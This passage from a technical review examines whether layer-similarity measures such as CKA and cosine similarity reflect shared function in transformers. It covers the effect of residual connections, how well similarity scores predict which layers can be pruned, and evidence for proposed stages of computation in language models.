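If the updates had their real sizes but were unrelated, the layers of most models would be less similar than in the simple reference. Updates in these models tend to grow with depth, so later ones outweigh earlier ones. For Qwen3.5-27B, the average similarity would be 0.23 instead of 0.51. Including the embedding hardly changes the result. Accumulation alone therefore explains less of the similarity in most models than the formula 2L/(L + 1) implies.

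Adding the measured correlations between updates brings the reference below the measured value in all sixteen models. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that correlated updates largely explain the gap. The reference is close for OLMo-2-7B, but for Llama and Mistral the measured value is 40% to 44% higher. This last reference is nearly the same for every model except Gemma, so it cannot explain why the others differ. The correction may lower the reference too far because CKA is never negative. An update that exactly cancels an earlier one has a CKA of 1 with it, the same as an update that repeats it.

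Two layers can make correlated updates without serving the same function. If both respond to a passage's topic but write to different directions of the residual stream, their updates can have a CKA of 1 even if later layers use them for different purposes. Averaging over a passage's tokens also hides differences between the layers' updates if those differences cancel out within the passage.

### Similarity in untrained networks

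Gahtan and colleagues also ran the passages through models with random weights, which have not learned any function. The table gives the average entry of the similarity matrix, which is 1 divided by the effective depth.

| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.74 | 0.72 |

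High average similarity is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything, let alone that its layers share a learned function. A layer with random weights still tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, which probably explains why even these updates are correlated.

On average, though, training makes the layers of Llama much less alike and those of Qwen3.5-4B much more alike. Gahtan and colleagues describe the trained and random values as lying in the same low range, but they compare effective depth divided by the number of layers, which changes by only 0.012 in Llama.

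One experiment tested the role of residual connections directly by training a 12-layer language model on Shakespeare and multiplying the state carried forward at each connection by a factor γ.

| γ | Effective depth | Update length relative to the state | Did the network learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.32 | yes |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.82 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.82 | no |
| 0.25 | 3.22 | 1.25 | no |

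The two networks with the weakest carry never did better than guessing characters by their overall frequency. Their higher effective depth was present from the start of training, so it comes from the architecture. In the row for 0.75, the updates were more than twice as large relative to the state, but the layers remained just as similar, so small updates cannot fully explain the similarity. These results come from two or three runs per setting of one very small model, and larger models may behave differently.

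### Cosine similarity and CKA in transformers

Researchers sometimes support a grouping by showing that a second measure gives similar results. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) compared CKA with cosine similarity in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They subtracted the overall average from each layer, computed the cosine for every image and averaged the results. The two measures rose together towards the last layer, so Jiang and colleagues consider the simpler cosine sufficient for transformers.

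They attribute this agreement to residual connections, which keep a layer's representation from rotating relative to the one before. As a check, they trained nine-layer perceptrons on handwritten digits. With residual connections, CKA followed the accuracy of the network's final classifier when applied to each layer. Without them, CKA matched neither the accuracy nor the cosine.

The reference with unrelated updates produces the same agreement. If the updates for one input are equally long and at right angles, the cosine between states i and j is

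i / √(i · j) = √(i / j)

which is the square root of the CKA. Layers 8 and 32, for example, have a CKA of 0.25 and a cosine of 0.5. The two measures must then rise and fall together, so the second adds no independent evidence that the layers do similar work.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the cosine similarity between two layers increases as the layers get closer, assuming that each input's state moves in a straight line and in equal steps from the first layer to the last, so that every layer adds the same vector. Unrelated updates, the opposite extreme, also make closer layers more similar. A matrix in which similarity falls with distance is therefore compatible with both identical and unrelated updates.

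The size of the difference between the measures may be more useful than their agreement. With unrelated updates, the cosine is always higher than CKA. But in all seven language models for which Gahtan and colleagues computed effective depth with both measures, the cosine gave the higher effective depth, and so the lower average similarity. For OLMo-2-1B, the average similarity was 0.46 by cosine and 0.88 by CKA. Layers that write related information in new directions would produce this pattern, since CKA ignores rotation and the cosine does not.

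### Benchmarks and sample size

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 similarity measures through six tests on image, language and graph networks. Two tests check whether the similarity score between two networks reflects differences in their accuracy or individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can distinguish networks trained with different amounts of label noise, misleading shortcuts in the data, or image and text augmentation. The last checks whether a measure gives lower scores to layers that are further apart in the same network.

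No measure was best overall. Linear CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Results also varied within a field. CKA scored a perfect 1.00 at separating image classifiers by the shortcuts they had learned, but only 0.38 on a BERT trained to judge film reviews. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an earlier comparison in which no measure was consistently best either.

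The ranking is of limited help for grouping layers. The first five tests compare separate networks, using only the last hidden layer. The sixth compares layers within a network, but a stack of layers with unrelated updates would pass it perfectly. A measure can therefore do well on that test without being able to distinguish layers that share a function from layers that are similar only because they share a running sum.

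Linear CKA also depends on the number of inputs. For states that are random noise, with n inputs and d independent units, it is about d / (n + d) instead of 0. With 10,000 inputs and 1,024 units this is 0.093, the same value Gahtan and colleagues measured on random data. With 1,000 inputs it would be 0.51. Real representations vary in fewer independent directions, which makes the error smaller, but a researcher who uses a few hundred texts on a wide model could still get high scores just because there are too few inputs.

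*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a correction to similarity scores. The researcher repeatedly shuffles one layer's inputs so that its rows no longer match the other layer's, and computes the score each time. The original score is then rescaled so that a high percentile of the shuffled scores becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. This removes the effect of sample size, but not that of residual connections. Residual connections give the two layers shared terms in their sums, and shuffling breaks the match between those terms too, so the corrected score still counts them as similarity.

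### Changing the scores without changing the outputs

Similarity scores can also vary while a network's behaviour stays almost the same. Davari and colleagues created two clouds of 10,000 points each in 1,000 dimensions and moved one of them without changing the distances within it. The clouds remained separate, but the CKA between the original and the altered data soon fell below 0.2. They then took a trained classifier's representations of CIFAR-10 images and moved some of them in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both versions with more than 90% accuracy. In a real network, such a shift does not affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights are at right angles to the shift.

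Researchers raised the CKA between all layers of a small classifier. They also retrained it to keep its outputs while making its similarity matrix look like a picture, such as a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword. The resulting matrices closely resembled these pictures, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Lowering the CKA between all layers reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point. A network's outputs therefore don't determine the boundaries in its similarity matrix.

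Networks aren't normally trained to produce a particular matrix, so this doesn't prove that ordinary boundaries are arbitrary. Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter the shifts they studied, and they recommend using several measures rather than abandoning CKA. But in one of their experiments, which involved no manipulation, the early layers of a normally trained classifier had fairly high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels and with those of an untrained one. The filters in these layers looked completely different, and linear probes showed that the layers were not equally useful.

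In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on handwritten digits, half of them with an additional objective that pushed individual units to specialise in one digit. Both kinds reached about 98.5% accuracy. The average CKA between normal and specialised networks was 0.976, the same as between normal networks. Yet the specialised networks relied on more separate pathways for each digit and did somewhat worse on heavily blurred images (28.2% against 31.8%). The identical score is not surprising, because CKA is meant to ignore how a layer distributes information over its units, but it means that two layers can score 0.976 while their units are organised quite differently.

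## Does similarity predict which layers can be removed?

In 2024, two methods made similarity a standard guide for removing layers from language models. Both assume that a model can probably do without a layer if the residual stream points in almost the same direction before and after it. Researchers have since compared similarity scores with the damage caused by removing layers. The agreement ranges from very weak to very close, depending on the model, the test and the method of comparison.

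### ShortGPT and angular distance

ShortGPT gives each layer a Block Influence score:

BI = 1 − average of cos( state before the layer, state after it )

The average is taken over all tokens in a sample of texts. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores all at once, without retraining.

Gromov and colleagues delete a run of consecutive layers instead. To remove n layers, they measure the angular distance between the states entering layers ℓ and ℓ + n, for every possible ℓ, and delete the run with the smallest distance. Brief retraining, which they call healing, then repairs some of the damage.

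For a single layer and a single token, the two scores hold the same information. A cosine of 0.98 gives a BI of 0.02 and an angular distance of 0.064. This is not always true for several layers. A cosine of 0.98 is a turn of about 11.5 degrees, and ten such turns can cancel out or add up to 115 degrees. The ten BI scores are the same in both cases, but the angular distance across all ten layers differs.

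Gromov and colleagues could remove up to half of a model's layers before its accuracy on question answering collapsed. But in Llama-2-70B, accuracy fell as soon as they began removing layers on two other tests: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

ShortGPT also harms some tasks more than others. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to remove a quarter of Llama-2-7B. The average score on ten tests fell from 48.93 to 43.28, which they count as 88% of the original performance. But the score for summarising news articles roughly halved, from 19.67 to 10.06. The average also includes a three-way test on which the full model scored 32.98%, no better than guessing. Removing layers can hardly lower a score that is already at chance, so including such tests makes the pruned model look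 better.

### Geometric, functional and informational redundancy

In *Skip-It?*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) define several meanings of "redundant" separately. Let X₁ be the representation before a layer, X₂ the representation after it, and Z the quantity that the network should predict.

| Redundancy | What has to be small | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | the average distance between X₁ and X₂ | The layer hardly moves the representation |
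| Functional | the average of ‖ E[Z given X₂] − E[Z given X₁] ‖² | The best prediction from X₂ is close to the best prediction from X₁ |
| Informational | H(X₂ given X₁), the uncertainty about X₂ once X₁ is known | X₁ almost determines X₂ |

Informational redundancy is little help in deciding which layers can be skipped, as Hartman and colleagues point out, because every layer's input completely determines its output. It is more useful for checking whether one token's representation duplicates another's.

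Geometric redundancy implies functional redundancy only if the best prediction changes smoothly. Hartman and colleagues prove a bound for vectors of length 1 whose average cosine distance is below ε/2. If moving X₂ by a small amount changes the best prediction by at most α times that amount, and β is the corresponding limit for X₁, then the functional difference is below 2(α² + β²)ε.

The earlier example with the features x and y shows how strongly the limit depends on α. Layer A held x, and layer B added a tenth of y. The cosine distance between them is about 0.005, so ε is about 0.01. A slope α of 1 is enough to predict x, which gives a limit of 0.02. The predictor for y has to turn a difference of 0.2 in the vector into a difference of 2 in the answer, so α is about 10 and the limit is about 2. The actual functional difference for y is 1, because layer A contains nothing about y. The small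 distance therefore gives a strong guarantee for predicting x but almost none for predicting y.

Even a layer that is functionally redundant in this formal sense may not be removable. The definition allows a new best predictor for each representation, much as probing does. If a layer only rotates the state by 90 degrees, for example, a predictor fitted to the unrotated state works just as well, so the layer is functionally redundant. But the next layer was trained on the rotated state, so deleting the rotation could ruin the network's performance.

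Cosine similarity, angular distance and CKA all measure geometric redundancy. Deletion experiments test for functional redundancy in the everyday sense, meaning that the remaining trained layers still do the task. None of the experiments below measures informational redundancy.

### Small changes that later layers amplify

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) directly compare the geometric score with the loss from deletion in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. They first prove that, for any set of distinct labelled inputs and any small number ε, there is a transformer that answers every input correctly, but deleting its lowest-scoring layer, which has a score of exactly ε, makes every answer wrong.

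The construction requires later layers to amplify the small change that the crucial layer makes. It also requires other layers to make large changes in directions that don't affect the output, so that they look more important than the crucial one.

To see how often this happens outside a constructed network, Hinostroza and colleagues also deleted single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured accuracy on ten data sets. They left out the layers at both ends, which are clearly important. The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so the score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in OLMo. Layer 16 of that model had a very low score, but deleting it cut accuracy by an average of 66%.

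They also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time, so the score did hardly better than chance, though requiring the exact rank is a very strict test. When they ignored small errors, the score was still wrong in 53.6% of cases.

They instead measure the loss of accuracy directly. They temporarily delete each layer in turn, permanently remove the one whose deletion lowers accuracy least, and repeat. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on eight benchmarks after they removed 25% of the model without retraining.

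| Basis for choosing what to remove | Separate choice for each benchmark | One choice for all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 69.99% | 69.99% |
| Accuracy after deletion | 67.49% | 65.04% |
| Cosine similarity of a layer's input and output | 59.54% | 60.10% |
| Cosine similarity of the model's outputs | 57.60% | 56.22% |
| Perplexity after deletion | 54.88% | 47.06% |

Choosing layers by cosine similarity worked much worse than choosing them by measured accuracy, but better than two methods that check the model's output after each deletion. Checking the output is therefore not enough if the check measures the wrong thing. The accuracy method also had an advantage because it chose layers using training questions from the same benchmarks. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead chose layers by accuracy on C4, a collection of web text, the average fell to 50.23%, well below the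 result with cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity also takes far less computation, because it scores every layer in one pass over the texts, whereas the accuracy method needs a separate pass for each possible deletion. Pruning took about 9 minutes with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with the accuracy method.

### The length of the update

Chen and colleagues suspect that cosine similarity is misleading partly because it ignores vector length. If a layer doubles every vector in the residual stream, its input and output have a cosine similarity of 1, so its BI is 0. Transformer layers usually rescale their input, so the doubling might not change the next layer's update. But every later update would count for half as much relative to the rest of the stream.

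SimDiff therefore combines the direction of the change with its size:

importance = α · σ(size of the update) + (1 − α) · (1 − cos) / 2

The function σ maps the size of the update to the range from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues measure this size as either the average squared length of the update, which emphasises rare large changes, or the average absolute change per unit, which emphasises steady ones. They set α by pruning the model with different values of α and comparing perplexity on 100 texts.

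They compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The figures are average accuracies on eight multiple-choice tests, without retraining.

| Layers removed | ShortGPT | SimDiff, squared length | SimDiff, absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.77% | 62.77% | 62.77% |
| 4 | 56.48% | 56.62% | 56.19% |
| 6 | 52.75% | 53.02% | 52.74% |
| 8 | 36.81% | 49.01% | 49.01% |
| 10 | 39.21% | 43.36% | 43.36% |
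| 12 | 38.68% | 38.77% | 41.21% |

Using the size of the update gives no benefit when removing up to six layers. But accuracy drops by 16 points when ShortGPT removes two more, so at least one of those two was a bad choice once the first six were gone. Chen and colleagues describe the result as 59% of the original performance, but guessing would score about 34% on these tests. ShortGPT keeps only about a tenth of the original model's advantage over guessing, compared with about half for SimDiff.

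SimDiff avoids this collapse, but the reason is less clear. The search for α tests the pruned model and rejects bad choices, which ShortGPT never does. The formula also barely distinguishes fairly long updates from very long ones, because σ turns a squared length of 10 into 0.99995 and one of 100 into almost exactly 1.

SimDiff's advantage over ShortGPT on Llama-2-7B depends on a single test. The version with squared length averaged 44.74, ahead of ShortGPT's 43.28. But it scored 60.58% on a two-choice test about the meaning of pronouns, where the full model scored only 37.50%. Without that test, ShortGPT would have the higher average, 44.03 against 42.97.

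### Different tests give different removable layers

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, tested whether redundancy is a fixed property of a layer. If it is, every sensible test should identify roughly the same layers. They removed seven or nine layers from each of three language models with about 8 billion parameters. They judged deletions either by perplexity on C4 or by the margin by which the model preferred correct to incorrect answers on commonsense questions.

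Selecting layers by perplexity removed consecutive layers from the middle and later parts of the network, while selecting them by answer margin removed more scattered layers. This is functional evidence that calling a layer "removable" requires stating the test used. But the measure and the data changed together, so the comparison does not show which of them changed the selection.

The search method usually mattered less. Kim and colleagues tried seven algorithms, from ranking the layers once to evolutionary search. When they used perplexity to choose seven layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B, the average perplexity on three text collections was between 19.59 and 21.02 for every algorithm. With nine layers removed, the range widened to 25.51–49.92, so the conclusion that search adds little fits moderate pruning best.

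Hinostroza and colleagues measured accuracy throughout, so the choice of measure can't explain why the effect of deleting a layer varied between their data sets. Removing block 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on mathematics instructions but only 1% on program code. Removing block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics data and lowered it by about 6% on the code. Cosine scores looked nearly the same on all these data sets.

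If a layer matters for mathematics but not for code, a similarity score that is the same for both must misjudge the layer's importance to at least one of them. So when a method removes the same layers whichever texts it uses to compute similarity, as LoRP did, that stability isn't necessarily a strength.

### Generated text and mathematics

Multiple-choice tests can hide severe damage, because the model only has to prefer one given answer to the others. Kim and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen3-8B, chosen using a single ranking by answer margin. The model still answered 55.39% of questions correctly on six tests, compared with 74.09% for the full model and about 37.5% for guessing. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.71 to 8,623.8, which means it had practically lost the ability to predict text. When they ranked the layers by perplexity instead, perplexity rose only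 to 17.53.

Removing even one layer can lower accuracy on a demanding test. When Garcia (2026) deleted one layer from Qwen3-8B in *No Free Swap*, perplexity rose by only 2.5%. The model kept 95.7% of its accuracy on HellaSwag but 74.9% on LAMBADA, where it has to produce the exact last word of a passage.

Removing layers reduces accuracy more on mathematics and programming tasks. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) skipped the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the highest cosine similarity between input and output, without retraining the model. On two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming tasks, the model kept an average of 85% of its accuracy with two of its 28 layers skipped, 43% with four and 5% with six.

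One likely reason is that errors accumulate over a long answer. If a solution needs 100 correct tokens in a row and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole solution is right 37% of the time. At 97% per token, that falls to 5%. On a multiple-choice test with one decision per question, the same change would lower the score by only about two percentage points.

Gromov and colleagues interpreted the early failures on reasoning tests as a sign that reasoning needs more of the network's depth. But part of the effect comes from using cosine similarity to choose which layers to remove. When Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B and chose layers by accuracy on training examples of each task, the model still scored over 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed. On GSM8K, removing two blocks did little damage. Choosing by cosine similarity had failed to identify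 layers that these tasks did not need. Two blocks is a small number, so the result weakens the argument about reasoning but does not refute it.

### Retraining makes the choice less important

Brief retraining can nearly erase the difference between good and bad choices of which layers to remove. Hinostroza and colleagues retrained their pruned models with LoRA and rescaled the scores so that 0 is the score from guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

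| Share of layers removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine similarity | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | competitive with both |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

At 25%, similarity has little practical value if the model will be retrained anyway. At 50%, choosing layers by similarity is clearly better than choosing at random and clearly worse than choosing by measured accuracy. The researchers used the test questions to decide when to stop training, which makes all the scores somewhat too high, but they did this for every method.

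Retraining did not restore the full model's performance in Chen and colleagues' experiments either. They removed 12 layers from Llama-3.1-8B using two versions of SimDiff, then retrained each shortened model with one pass through a set of instructions. Retraining raised the average score from 38.77% to 50.10% with one version and from 41.21% to 49.76% with the other. The version that started out worse finished slightly ahead, so the damage just after layers are removed does not perfectly predict the result after retraining.

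### Replacing a layer or swapping two

If two layers do the same work, one should be able to take the other's place. Garcia tests this by replacement and by interchange. Replacement overwrites layer i's weights with a copy of layer j's, so layer j runs twice and layer i not at all. Interchange swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run once. Garcia scores each change by how far it moves the model's next-token probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For replacement, Garcia tries both directions and keeps the larger divergence.

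Both are functional tests, but neither tests whether a layer can be removed. Suppose layer i always adds (1, 0) to the stream and layer j always adds (0, 1).

| Change to the network | Total added by the two positions |
|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) |
| Swap i and j | (1, 1) |
| Replace i with a copy of j | (0, 2) |
| Delete j | (1, 0) |

Swapping two layers can change nothing even if they do different things and the network needs both, because a swap tests only whether their order matters. Garcia's argument for using swaps in pruning therefore adds a condition about the size of the updates. If order hardly matters and one layer's update is small, deleting that layer should do little harm. The paper presents this as an argument supported by experiments, not as a guarantee.

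The two tests can also give very different results in real models. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia compared 102 pairs of layers at most three positions apart. Eighteen had an interchange score below 0.10, but no pair had a replacement score that low. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement score below 0.05.

Garcia then removed layers according to each score, without retraining the model, and measured the rise in perplexity. SLEB deletes layers one at a time and rechecks the model's predictions after each deletion.

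| Basis for choosing layers | Qwen3-8B, 3 removed | Qwen3-8B, 5 removed | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 removed | Llama-3.1-8B, 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 10.2% | 45.4% | 40.3% | 85.0% |
| Replacement | 48.1% | 116.5% | 39.1% | 84.7% |
| SLEB | 11.2% | 46.2% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| Block Influence | 20.3% | 259.8% | 489.5% | 764.7% |
| One random choice | 17.2% | not given | 40.4% | 142.1% |

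On Qwen3-8B, interchange did far better than replacement, but part of that success depends on also choosing to remove all the layers from one region, layers 15 to 21. When Garcia spread the removals out, perplexity rose by 15.3% and 55.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, interchange and replacement did equally well, but with three layers removed neither was really better than the random choice.

The geometric scores did poorly in these runs. With three layers removed from Qwen3-8B, Block Influence and CKA (24.3%) both did worse than the random choice, although a single random choice is a weak baseline. Accuracy collapsed with Block Influence on Llama-3.1-8B, but Chen and colleagues removed six layers from the same model with ShortGPT and kept 84% of its accuracy. Garcia's version removed layers 2, 3 and 5, which are very close to the input. Neither paper explains the difference, so these two columns are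 weak evidence against Block Influence in general.

Even a score that correlates well with the damage from removing each layer can lead to the wrong choice of layers. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-8B, replacement scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the damage from removing single layers, compared with 0.57 for interchange and about 0.35 for both Block Influence and CKA. But when Garcia removed three layers from that model, replacement gave the worst selection of any method in the table. The correlation is computed over all layers, including those that are obviously essential, while pruning depends only on the few at the bottom of the ranking.

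Layers that behave similarly don't necessarily have similar weights. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium had the lowest replacement score in the model. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, but merging the two layers by averaging their weights raised it by 677.1%. If two layers compute nearly the same thing in different ways, averaging their weights may produce a layer that no longer computes it.

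### Early layers in LLaDA

LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills in the gaps over many rounds rather than writing from left to right. The representations in its early layers are almost identical by cosine similarity, sometimes across more than 15 layers. In most left-to-right language models, the later layers are more similar to each other.

In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) traced much of this similarity to channel 3848, one coordinate of the model's residual stream. Its value is very large for every token through roughly the first half of the network, up to five times the next largest outlier.

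One such channel can dominate the score. Suppose two states have the same value a in that channel, and their remaining components form perpendicular vectors of length 1. Their cosine similarity is a² / (a² + 1), which is 0.96 when a = 5 and 0.99 when a = 10, even though the states are unrelated outside that channel.

When Conzelmann and colleagues left the channel out of the calculation, the similarity fell, but the layers were still more alike than those of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the channel from the model itself lowered accuracy on a small sample of GSM8K from 83% to 0%, and the model repeated single words endlessly. Removing Llama's largest channel lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

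The network may depend on the channel without needing the next few layers, because the residual stream carries the channel forward whether or not those layers run.

Goel and colleagues tested this by skipping the layers with the highest cosine similarity between input and output, but never two in a row. The table shows the average share of accuracy that remained on the two mathematics and two programming sets. Dream is a diffusion model that started from the trained weights of Qwen2.5.

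| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 5% |

Differences of a few points are probably noise, since LLaDA sometimes scored higher with layers removed. But the gap with six layers removed is much larger. Goel and colleagues attribute it to diffusion training, and say that Dream still resembles the model it started from. The models also differ in their data and number of layers, so this comparison alone cannot establish the cause.

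Conzelmann and colleagues found support for part of the explanation by training two small models that differed only in their training objective. The first four layers had an average similarity of 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the other. This difference can't come from the architecture, which was the same in both models, or from the outlier, which the small diffusion model did not have.

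Within LLaDA, cosine similarity helped to choose which layers to skip, but only when combined with the rule against skipping neighbouring layers. With six layers skipped, this method kept 94% of the accuracy on GSM8K and 83% on HumanEval, a programming test, while a random choice of layers kept 77% and 36%. With eight layers skipped, the method kept 94% and 60%, but the figures fell to 40% and 8% when Goel and colleagues allowed consecutive layers to be skipped. Neighbouring layers can each make a small change that adds up to one the network needs.

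Conzelmann and colleagues also pruned LLaDA, but they removed individual weights rather than whole layers. When they removed half the weights, taking more from the early layers gave a result 8.4% better than taking more from the late ones. In Llama, the same choice made the result 8.4% worse. This agrees with the similarity scores, although a layer that works with half its weights is not necessarily removable.

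### Every interval in three 3D-vision models

The most complete comparison of similarity and damage comes from vision models. VGGT, π³ and VGGT-Ω are related models that estimate camera positions and the three-dimensional shape of a scene from several pictures. Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, deleted every possible run of consecutive layers from the part of each model that combines the pictures. Two of the models have 48 layers in that part, which gives 1,176 runs each, and the third has 36, which gives 666, for a total of 3,018.

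They measured seven kinds of error in position and shape, divided each increase in error by the largest increase of its kind, and averaged the results. This gave them a functional map of the damage that they could compare with geometric scores for the same runs.

The map has two regions where deletions do little harm, a wide one near the start and a narrow one near the end. Deleting the layers between them does much more harm. Both regions appeared in all three models, indoors and outdoors. Growth of the residual stream cannot explain this pattern, since by itself it would make the late layers look the most redundant.

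In VGGT-Ω, similarity predicted the damage well. For each run, Zhang and colleagues compared the state before it with the state after it.

| Score | Correlation with measured damage | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | about 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Cosine similarity | above 0.9 | about 0.25 |
| CCA | above 0.9 | about 0.25 |

These correlations are far higher than those in language models, partly because the runs compared here range from one layer to all 48. Deleting 40 layers usually changes the state more and does more harm than deleting one, which by itself produces a high correlation. Hinostroza and colleagues compared only single layers.

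Choosing between runs of layers with the same total length is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues allowed one or two separate runs and estimated the damage from deleting two by adding the damage from deleting each alone. This works because the damage was nearly additive within the two harmless regions. After they deleted one run, the map for a second run correlated with the original at 0.97 or higher.

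CKA generally gave the best choices among the similarity scores, despite its slightly lower correlation. When a method adds two predictions, it also adds their errors. If a score underestimates the damage of every run by 0.25, it underestimates the damage of two runs together by 0.5, which makes pairs look better than single runs even though the score ranks single runs perfectly.

On VGGT-Ω and π³, choosing which layers to remove by CKA worked almost as well as choosing by measured damage. On VGGT, CKA did worse once more than 16 layers were removed. CKA also needs much less computing. If testing one deletion on one scene takes a second, the full map of measured damage for 48 layers and 100 scenes takes about 33 hours, while CKA takes less than one hour.

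Choosing layers by CKA or by measured damage gave the same set for the final shortened models. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 of 48 layers from VGGT-Ω, 16 of 36 from π³ and 10 of 48 from VGGT. They added a linear correction at each gap, fitted to a small set of scenes without retraining the rest of the network. The average error in camera position rose from 0.31 to 0.33 metres in VGGT-Ω and from 0.36 to 0.37 in π³. In VGGT it rose from 0.90 to 1.12, although that model lost the fewest layers.

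## Do layer groups match stages of computation in transformers?

Deleting layers, as was done with VGGT and its relatives, shows which layers a network can lose, but not what they do. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose that language models go through the same four stages of computation between input and output. They look for signs of these stages in 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

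### Four proposed stages

| Stage | Proposed work | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early layers |
| Feature engineering | Work out what the words mean in their context | Up to about the midpoint |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these meanings into candidates for the next token | From about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Rule out unlikely candidates and settle the probabilities | Roughly the last tenth |

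For a text that begins "They rowed to the bank of the", the first stage would join the pieces of any words that the model had split. The second would determine that "bank" means the land beside water rather than a financial institution. The third would raise the scores of "river", "lake" and "canal" as possible next words, and the fourth would lower the scores of words that no longer fit.

The preprint's abstract calls the scheme "a framework", but the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls it "a hypothesis", a weaker term that fits the evidence better.

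### Deleting and swapping layers

The main experiments use four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Lad and colleagues delete one layer or swap two adjacent layers, without retraining, and compare the altered model's predictions with the original's.

The models generally kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token when a layer was deleted or swapped, except at the ends of the network. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model and spread the predictions over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

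Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is really an extension of the embedding. They also write that it depends only on the current token, which can't be literally true, because a transformer's first layer has an attention step that can draw on earlier tokens. Their conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because all later layers learned to work with states that the first layer had changed, and removing that layer gives them unfamiliar input.

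In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations can run in either order. That doesn't mean the two layers do the same thing, as Garcia's swaps showed.

These interventions show that the early layers are sensitive, the middle layers are robust and, in some models, the final layers are sensitive too. They don't separate the feature engineering stage from the prediction ensembling stage, because both lie largely in the middle layers. The case for four stages therefore depends on other measurements.

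### Separate evidence for each stage

**Detokenization.** Attention heads in early layers focus strongly on nearby tokens, and this focus weakens with depth. Lad and colleagues also looked for heads that join the pieces of a word. They compared sequences of 16 tokens in which the last four formed one word, such as "circumnavigate", with sequences in which they didn't. In one head of Pythia-2.8B, the last piece of the word attended most strongly to the first piece, which did not happen in the other sequences. This is good evidence that some early heads contribute to detokenization, but it doesn't show where detokenization ends, because the focus on nearby tokens weakens gradually.

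**Feature engineering.** A linear probe classified whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences ("bank", for example, has different meanings in "river bank" and "robbed bank"). Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. To test whether the model was already using such information to predict the next token, Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to read predictions from the intermediate states. The entropy of these predictions stayed high in the first half of the layers, meaning that the probability was spread over many tokens.

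One sign of **prediction ensembling** is that, from about the midpoint, entropy fell and the early predictions moved towards the final ones. Another comes from single neurons in the small network inside each layer. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and applying the model's output step to that vector shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Prediction neurons make a few tokens much more likely, and suppression neurons make a few much less likely. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint in all 16 models and were most common at about 85% of the depth.

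The evidence that these neurons work as an ensemble is weaker. Lad and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 32 neurons to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than probes that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. But extra inputs can improve a probe's predictions even if the model doesn't combine those neurons in the same way. The probe also has an easier task than the model, because it only has to answer one yes-or-no question, while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

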